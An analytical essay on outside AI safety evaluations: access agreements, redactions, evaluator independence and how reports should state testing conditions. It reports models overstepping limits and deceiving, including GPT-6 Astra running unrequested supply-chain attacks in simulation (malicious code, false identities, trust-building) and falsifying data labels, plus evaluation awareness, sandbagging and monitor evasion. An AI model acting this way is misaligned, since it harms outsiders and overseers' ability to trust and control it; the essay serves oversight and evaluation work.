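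Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse model internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a team that helps debug a training run isn't well placed to judge it independently.

Accounts of the Anthropic agreement differ on whether METR is denied certain information or may see it but not publish it. CNA reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture would remain off limits to METR. An earlier CNA version of the same day's news, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as grounds for redaction, and UA.News gives a similar account. The difference matters because METR could base a conclusion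 on information it had seen, even if it couldn't publish it, but not on information it had never seen.

For customer data and legal advice, either rule is easy to defend. Excluding architecture is harder to defend, because architecture can affect safety directly. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in activations and less in written text, a monitor that reads the text would catch less, and an evaluator who didn't know about the design might not realise why.

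### Who decides what the public reads?

Before Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about leaking trade secrets, Reuters reported that week. A person familiar with the matter said that Anthropic had since become more open in its talks. When METR summarised its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. But under the October agreement, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices.

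Redactions remain difficult because the same fact can be a trade secret and the best evidence of a risk. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes because the software that scores it during training gives confident answers higher marks. A rival would like to know how that software works, and an outside researcher would need the same details to check the finding. If the developer redacts them, readers have to trust the evaluator's conclusion.

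OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because unfavourable findings will often contain confidential details. However, Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights, and will also report which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so someone outside OpenAI's management can check whether the company removed anything for the wrong reason, though the committee is still part of the foundation's board.

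The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. Transluce will test at least one such model but can publish only its results on released ones. Under the same rule, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have had to omit most of their account, because nearly all the attacking agents ran on an internal model. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping unreleased models secret, but outside scrutiny could be most useful for these models, because companies often run their newest models internally for months with broad permissions. Delaying publication until a model's release would protect the secret and still give the public the results eventually, except for models that the company never releases.

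Staff interviews raise a similar conflict. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a sensible reason for this rule, since employees can be mistaken or speak loosely, and a formal statement is easier to hold a company to. But suppose an engineer mentions that nobody reads a certain kind of alert at weekends. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo needs the alert records to prove it, and those may be outside its agreed scope. Apollo could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement and explain how this limited its conclusions.

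METR had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access and redactions. OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce go a long way towards that openness, but they don't provide for freely chosen, private conversations. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps when an assessor knows whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without the company knowing.

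Such an employee might also fear being fired. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face. According to thezvi, the stated ground was some form of inappropriate information-sharing during an outside collaboration on safety, and he doesn't claim to know whether the dismissals were justified. A company must be able to act if staff leak secrets, and it would be wrong to assume that OpenAI punished these researchers for criticising it. Still, employees who can't tell exactly what they are allowed to share may well tell an assessor as little as possible. A written list of what staff may discuss with assessors, with a promise not to punish anyone who keeps to it, would help both sides.

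### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that publishes embarrassing findings could lose future invitations, even if its contract allowed it to publish. Financial ties can add to the pressure not to publish. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a developer from inside while doing other significant business with it.

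By that standard, Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture looks doubtful. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, so Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract by publishing a damaging report. Direct payment is a smaller concern, since companies pay their financial auditors too. OpenAI's relationship with Goodfire raises a related question, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

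METR and Transluce avoid some of this by refusing payment from developers. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the fees. But it accepts access and free model usage from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also depends on developers to let it study unreleased models, and donations can't change that. A legal right of access would reduce that dependence, but the European Commission's new power doesn't give METR one.

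Some critics think the small number of evaluators is a bigger problem than their loyalties. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. Anthropic had compared its arrangement with METR to the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. Krell replied that big banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. He expects that six researchers who also have to design their own tests will spend most of their time trying to keep up, and that some things will go unreviewed.

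A rough calculation supports him. Six people reading the 1,300 or so transcripts from the Hugging Face inquiry full time, at one an hour, would have needed more than five weeks. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, later wrote that the AI agents the team used to read them often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A larger human team and better software for checking the agents' reports would help.

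But Krell's objection applies to a claim about the whole company. Six people can test a particular monitor or check one chapter of a risk report. Since the agreement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report, but it had reviewed earlier Anthropic reports without desks in the building, so the new reviews don't by themselves show what the new access adds. Other security specialists quoted by Global Security Mag were more positive, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the agreement the best news he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it.

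### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements fall short of that pledge. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that OpenAI can approve the members of assessment teams and set different terms for each assessor.

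Some of these restrictions would be compatible with the pledge. Employees don't necessarily see everything in a company either, and Transluce says OpenAI can screen its staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, much as an employer might. METR offered a more precise standard in October, when it wrote that evaluators should ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". OpenAI still doesn't meet this standard. One of its own researchers studying deception could presumably message a colleague without approval, or look at a second training run if the first raised questions.

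Anthropic comes closer, giving six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and encouraging its staff to talk to them. A person assessing risk wouldn't need most of the material it excludes or reserves the right to redact, with architecture as the main exception. Its agreements with other evaluators are at an early stage and much more limited, so SecureBio, for example, has no more freedom to publish than an evaluator with an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

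OpenAI doesn't claim that the first phase fulfils Altman's pledge. Its announcement refers instead to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it and other developers agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. thezvi thinks the new agreements may well satisfy that accord, but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A company spokesperson told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. There is some support for that expectation, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, although they haven't settled the details.

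The Apollo pilot is less encouraging. Apollo had planned to examine training, evaluations and internal deployment, and to test whether monitors could detect a model's attempts to subvert its developers' control. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. If Meinke's description is right, the pilot can't answer most of the questions Apollo set out in November, however much data it gets on that one part. Apollo had at least secured the right to describe such limits publicly, and the dispute became public less than three weeks after the pilot was announced.

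## How should a report state the access behind its results?

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in 29.2% of test runs GPT-6 Astra had carried out a complete attack that nobody had asked for, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had tested Astra before its release, in a simulation, with its cyber classifiers switched off. OpenAI designed those classifiers to block this kind of activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains all this near the top, but its headline mentions neither the simulation nor the classifiers. Someone who saw only the headline could reasonably have thought the released product had attacked real software.

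### What the Astra test measured

A supply-chain attack reaches its target by corrupting software that the target uses. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving models a difficult hacking exercise and naming the parts of a network they could attack. The list did not include the internet, but internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Most runs began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Other language models simulated everything Astra could reach, including the websites and the people on them.

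In a typical severe run, Astra found that the target used a piece of open-source software. Astra wrote malicious code, opened an account under a false identity and asked the volunteer who maintained the software to accept the change. Sometimes it sent harmless improvements first to build trust.

This is good evidence that Astra, without its classifiers, will sometimes attack outsiders to finish a task. Nothing in its instructions had suggested a supply-chain attack. If anything, the rate is an underestimate for these scenarios, because many runs reached their limit while Astra was still trying to open an account.

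AISI had a model write 100 scenarios, with guidance on what kinds of situation tend to bring out the behaviour, so Astra's rate isn't an estimate of how often it behaves this way in ordinary work. The ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing can't explain the gap between Astra and Sol. Each was run five times, so together they account for 50 of the 500 runs. If Astra had attacked in all 50, its rate in the other 450 would still have been about 21%.

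Astra's raw chain of thought, which AISI could read, raises a more serious doubt. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and Souly and colleagues think this may have driven some of the attacks. A model that attacks only when it correctly believes nobody can get hurt would be much less worrying. But according to AISI's findings in OpenAI's system card, models from other companies have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before exceeding their instructions, so such a belief offers limited protection.

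To get from this result to the public product, a reader needs a number that AISI did not measure:

completed attacks = attacks by the bare model × share that the safeguards miss

If the safeguards missed 1% of the attacks, about 0.3% of runs in these scenarios would end in a completed attack, rising to nearly 15% if they missed half. AISI thinks the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but its result is compatible with either figure.

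The wording of the instructions also mattered. On the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra acted against targets outside the exercise in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", that fell to 4 of 49. The headline's phrase "despite being told not to" best describes those four runs. A report should print the instructions the model received, because readers can't otherwise tell whether the model broke a rule or exploited a vague one.

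### How far a clean result extends

A test that finds no problems supports a claim only about the level of access the testers had. Apollo Research had three days to test a near-final version of Astra, and for two of those days it had fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100.

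That may be an enormous improvement, but at one reasoning setting Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment, because there was so much evaluation awareness and so little time for testing. OpenAI's system card included that conclusion and the number of days Apollo had. A reader who saw only "17 in 10,000" would have been far more confident than the testers were.

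Failures found with little access apply at deeper access levels much more reliably than clean results do, because a person with more access can still repeat the attack from an ordinary account. A clean result from deep access may not cover the public product, because testers who spent a month with a model's weights may never have tried the databases and tools that the product connects to it.

### Could an outsider reach the failure?

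Suppose testers find a jailbreak using classifier scores and accounts that are exempt from bans. A report should state how hard it would be for an outsider to find the same flaw. "Requires privileged access" is too vague, because it could mean that the testers needed the scores to find the attack at all or that the scores only saved them a week.

Computer security has a more precise way to describe this. The Common Criteria are an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment. Under the accompanying evaluation method, evaluators assign points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to use it and equipment that an attack requires. For knowledge, an attack gets 0 points if it needs only public information and 7 if it needs information restricted to a few teams inside the developer. For opportunity, it gets 0 points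 if the attacker's opportunity is unlimited and 10 if it is difficult to get. The total shows how capable an attacker would have to be.

The table applies those points to the invented jailbreak.

| | With the testers' privileges | Found by an outsider | Copied after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two weeks: 2 | Two months: 7 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
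| Knowledge of the product | Sensitive: 7 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult, because of bans: 10 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 15 | 23 | 1 |
| Attacker needed | Moderate | High | Basic |

An outsider can find this attack without inside knowledge but must work longer and keep replacing banned accounts, so the total is higher. Once somebody publishes the attack, almost anyone can use it. Smart card evaluators already score the work of developing an attack separately from that of repeating it, and AI red-teamers could do the same.

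The totals would be rough, because nobody has calibrated the points for language models. A ban that delays one criminal by a week may delay another by only an hour if they have a stock of stolen accounts. Still, a developer that disagreed with the 10 for opportunity could explain why, which is harder to do with a phrase like "unlikely in practice".

A judgement about reach also needs a date. In the ChatGPT Agent test that OpenAI described in 2025, the government testers changed their minds about whether the flaws would be useful to an attacker. A report published before then would have honestly stated a judgement that turned out to be wrong.

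### Scores that don't belong in one ranking

Comparing scores from different conditions can mislead even when each score is correct. At the same setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%, a difference of about 13 percentage points. At its maximum reasoning setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Comparing that with GPT-5.5's 27.7% would give a difference of 23 points, much of it due to the setting. Apollo used GPT-5.5 for the comparison because it didn't have access to the chain of thought of Sol, the more obvious choice.

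Different versions of a test cause the same problem. The system card gives an earlier result from AISI's supply-chain test, in which Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI later made the simulation more realistic, which may explain why Astra's rate in AISI's own report is 29.2%. If someone compared Astra's figure from the card with Sol's from AISI's report, Astra would look about twice as likely as Sol to attack. Using AISI's figures for both models, Astra is nearly five times as likely.

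A fair ranking requires more than matched access. OpenAI ran its own test of whether models attack things they shouldn't, also without the cyber safeguards. It took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises behind the Hugging Face intrusion, and put a second copy of the secret string in a nearby system that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did.

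OpenAI found that Astra respected limits better than Sol, and AISI found the reverse, with the safeguards off in both tests. These findings may not contradict each other, because the tests differed. OpenAI's test offered a shortcut inside the exercise, and the company's training had penalised cheating on other tasks. AISI's test offered what looked like the open internet, after a long run of failures. OpenAI also warns that zero attacks on two planted services doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. A table with a single column headed "unauthorised attacks" would hide these differences and OpenAI's caveat, even if every row had the same access.

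### What reporting proposals ask for

Casper and colleagues, who classified types of access in 2024, argued that auditors should disclose their access and methods because readers can't interpret the results otherwise. Later proposals listed specific things to report.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen et al., 2025) proposes that companies publish results from before and after they add safeguards. Reporting only the safeguarded model's results can understate how dangerous it would be if someone found a jailbreak, but readers also need those results to judge whether the safeguards work. AISI's supply-chain test provides only results from before safeguards were added. SecureBio's work on the same model provides both, because it measured what the helpful-only version could do and how often the safeguarded version refused.

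The pair of results is easy to ask for and useful to nearly every reader. But the two results differ in only one aspect of access, the safeguards. An evaluator could report both without mentioning that the developer allowed only four days of testing or refused to permit fine-tuning.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a much longer checklist, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. A report should identify the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to elicit its best performance. It should also give the number of runs, the uncertainty in the results and any notable disagreement about what they mean. Evaluators should say which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before seeing the results.

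All of this has to appear in one document. A company fails that criterion if it leaves out the human scores for a test because the test's creators published them elsewhere. The Astra results show why this rule helps. The system card gives AISI's earlier 12%, but readers have to know about a separate report to find the 29.2%.

McCaslin and colleagues would also let a developer withhold a dangerous or commercially sensitive detail if it gives that detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints a statement from that body about it. Readers still can't check the detail themselves, but someone outside the company has seen it.

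The checklist's creators wrote the first version for benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and don't consider it sufficient for red-teaming. It grades only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the company describes it clearly. Its summary has no line for who paid the evaluator, what access the developer refused or who could block publication.

*Audit Cards* (2025), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, proposes a card for reporting the context of an evaluation. The card covers the auditors' identity, the scope and methods of their work, the resources they could use, the integrity of the process and how the results were reviewed. The researchers found that most existing reports left out important context, including conflicts of interest and the auditors' access to the model.

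A good red-teaming report would combine these proposals. STREAM is the better guide to what happened during the test, while an audit card covers the relationship between tester and developer. Bowen and colleagues' pair of results should be near the top, where a journalist will see it.

### How METR's reports have changed

METR later had to explain that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was not an audit. It might not have needed to if the original publications had included a few lines about the work's access and purpose.

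METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 was much more explicit. Some of its conclusions depended on facts about the model and its training that only OpenAI knew, so METR asked the company for assurances and published an account of them. Readers could see what METR had tested and what it had taken on OpenAI's word. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication.

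A developer's assurance is weaker than a test but better than an unstated assumption, because it puts the company on record and anyone who later finds it was false can point to it. Its value depends on who gives it, since an engineer who ran the training knows things that a lawyer summarising a conversation with that engineer may not. A good attestation would therefore give the date, the role of the person responsible and how that person knows.

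METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which began in 2025 and continued in 2026, need a different kind of access statement. Anthropic makes a written case about the risk from its models, and METR judges whether the evidence supports it. Reviewers can spot a weak argument without prompting the model, but it is much harder for them to notice evidence that the company left out. A review should therefore list the documents the reviewers read, say whether they saw them unredacted and say whether they could question the staff who wrote them. It should also separate the claims the reviewers checked from those they only found plausible. METR, for example, checked Anthropic's internal monitoring by attacking it for three weeks.

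### When the evidence isn't enough

Financial auditors have dealt with missing evidence for much longer. Under International Standard on Auditing 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must change the opinion at the front of the report. How the opinion changes depends on how much of the accounts the missing evidence affects. "Material" means large enough to influence the decisions of people who rely on the accounts.

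| | Material, but confined to part of the accounts | Material and widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion: sound except for this part | Adverse opinion: the accounts are unreliable |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion: sound except for what the auditor couldn't check | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

The standard distinguishes finding a problem from being unable to look for one. AI evaluations often blur the two, usually in the developer's favour, because a report of "no evidence of dangerous ability" reads the same whether the testers had two months with the weights or two days with a chat window. With a disclaimer, evaluators could state plainly that they had reached no conclusion. The outside evaluator in effect issued a disclaimer when it declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because of evaluation awareness.

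Under the auditing standard, a refusal doesn't count as a limitation if the auditor can get adequate evidence another way, and the opinion can stand. For example, an AI developer might refuse to let an evaluator fine-tune a model but agree to run the evaluator's training script on company servers and return the complete results. This would be less convenient for the evaluator, who could still test for sandbagging.

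The standard also covers clients who restrict an audit after it has begun. The auditor asks management to remove the restriction and, if it refuses, tells the people who oversee management, normally the board. If the missing evidence could affect the accounts widely, the auditor should withdraw where that is practical and lawful, or else state in the report that it cannot give an opinion. An AI evaluator whose assignment is narrowed partway through could follow the same steps, and readers would learn about the change from the report instead of from a news story.

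A disclaimer from an AI evaluator would usually have weaker consequences than one from a financial auditor. The law requires many companies to have an audit, and a disclaimer can alarm their lenders and regulators. An AI developer can usually publish its model whatever an outside evaluator says, or choose a different evaluator next time. Auditors also have accounting rules to help them decide what is material. AI evaluators have no comparable agreement about which missing permission would change a conclusion, so they would need to explain that judgement in each report.

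### An access statement for an invented test

A company called Norwood is about to release Fern 3, a closed model. An outside evaluator, Larch, tests two of Norwood's claims: that Fern 3 can't break into a company network by itself, and that outsiders can't get the product to help them do so. Larch's access statement might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Ability test: helpful-only version saved on 3 March. Product test: release candidate of 17 March. Larch could not confirm that the candidate matches the model Norwood released. |
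| Safeguards | Ability test: all off. Product test: refusals and classifiers on at production settings, account bans off. |
| Model access | Prompts, control over the opening words of replies, raw chain of thought, token probabilities. No activations, gradients or fine-tuning. |
| Information | System prompt, list of safeguards, summary of Norwood's own hacking tests. No transcripts of those tests. Norwood's head of training attested on 20 March that the test tasks were not in the training data. |
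| Infrastructure | Classifier decisions on Larch's own traffic. No monitoring logs or alerts. |
| Time | 20 working days agreed, of which Larch lost 6 to a faulty interface. Three testers. |
| Elicitation effort | 40 simulated networks, 5 attempts at each, up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Scores were still rising at that limit. |
| Unplanned conditions | An error gave the model internet access in 4 of the 200 attempts. Larch excluded them. |
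| Requests refused | Fine-tuning, because customers can't fine-tune Fern 3. Monitoring logs, with no reason given. |
| Redactions | Two passages on classifier design. Larch believes that neither affects its conclusions. |
| Payment | No fee. Norwood supplied computing worth $30,000. |
| Approval | Norwood could remove confidential details but could not block publication or change conclusions. |

In the ability test, Fern 3 broke into 6 of the 40 networks. Norwood's first claim is therefore false, at least for networks like these, and the access Larch lacked could not have changed that. Six is a minimum, though, because the scores were still rising and Larch couldn't fine-tune the model to check for sandbagging.

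In the product test, Larch made 60 final runs with its most promising attacks, and none produced useful help with a break-in. By the 3/n rule, the success rate of that set of attacks is probably below 5%. Account bans were off, so a real attacker would have had a harder time than Larch did. But Larch had only 14 days, and other attacks may exist. Larch could reasonably give the second claim a qualified opinion, stating that no attack succeeded in this test, but that the search was short and Norwood may have changed the product before release.

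Larch never saw the alerts, so it can't say whether Norwood would notice an attack. If Norwood's press release claims that independent testers "found the company's defences effective", a reader can see from the infrastructure line that Larch tested only some of those defences.

The line for unplanned conditions can matter a lot, as AISI's tests show. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an exercise in which GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took control of part of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. AISI disclosed that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is still impressive because the models had to defeat the internal defences, but it isn't evidence that they could have got through the outer ones.

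AISI also disclosed that the safeguards were off, that nobody was responding to alerts and that a built-in Windows protection was disabled because it worked badly in the simulation. A company can compare these conditions with its own network and decide how much to worry about the result. A claim about "every completed run" should also come with the number of runs and the reason any of them stopped early.

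The same exercise shows why the line on time should cover the model's working time as well as the testers'. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run at 40 hours, it would have recorded at least half of those successes as failures. GPT-6.2 Astra's median was 15.4 hours, so the same limit would have made the gap between the two models look like a difference in ability, when much of it was a difference in speed.

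A fair list of refused requests contains those that mattered to the claims under test, with the developer's reason for each refusal and the conclusion it weakened. Evaluators may be tempted to leave refusals out because they want to be invited back. They might also ask for everything to look thorough, which would make a reasonable developer seem obstructive. Both sides could agree before testing that the list will be public, so that including a refusal doesn't look like an attack on the company.

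Too much detail in some entries would help attackers. Larch can report that it saw classifier decisions without publishing the score at which the classifier blocks a reply. If even a general description would be risky, it could use the kind of independent statement that McCaslin and colleagues suggest.

### One grade or a full profile?

Most people won't read a table with twelve entries. A regulator comparing 50 reports or a company choosing between models has good reason to want a grade. McCaslin and colleagues provide a grade for the quality of reporting. Each criterion earns 1 point if the report satisfies it, half a point if it partly does and nothing if it doesn't. They had five people score two real reports using a late draft of the scheme, then clarified the wording to make the scores more consistent.

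The problem is that every criterion has the same weight. A report loses one point out of more than 20 for failing to mention whether the safeguards were on, and the same for making no prediction about future models. The first omission is more serious because it leaves a reader unable to tell whether a low test score reflects the model's ability or its refusals. A company could leave out the most important fact about a test and still advertise a mark above 90%.

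Grading the access itself, as Charnock and colleagues do with AL1 to AL3, wouldn't help much either. A reader of Larch's test who wants to know about break-ins through the public product should care more about the 14 days and the final version of the model than about access to activations.

A better short form would give what auditors call an opinion on each claim and state the access in the same sentence. Larch could write, "With safeguards off and no fine-tuning, Fern 3 broke into 6 of 40 simulated networks in 14 days of testing." For Astra, it could be, "In a simulation designed to tempt it, with cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs." Both sentences are short enough for a news story, and their numbers are hard to quote without the conditions.

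A grade for completeness could still be useful alongside these opinions, provided that a report receives no grade if it omits the model version, the state of the safeguards, the length of the test or the developer's power over publication.
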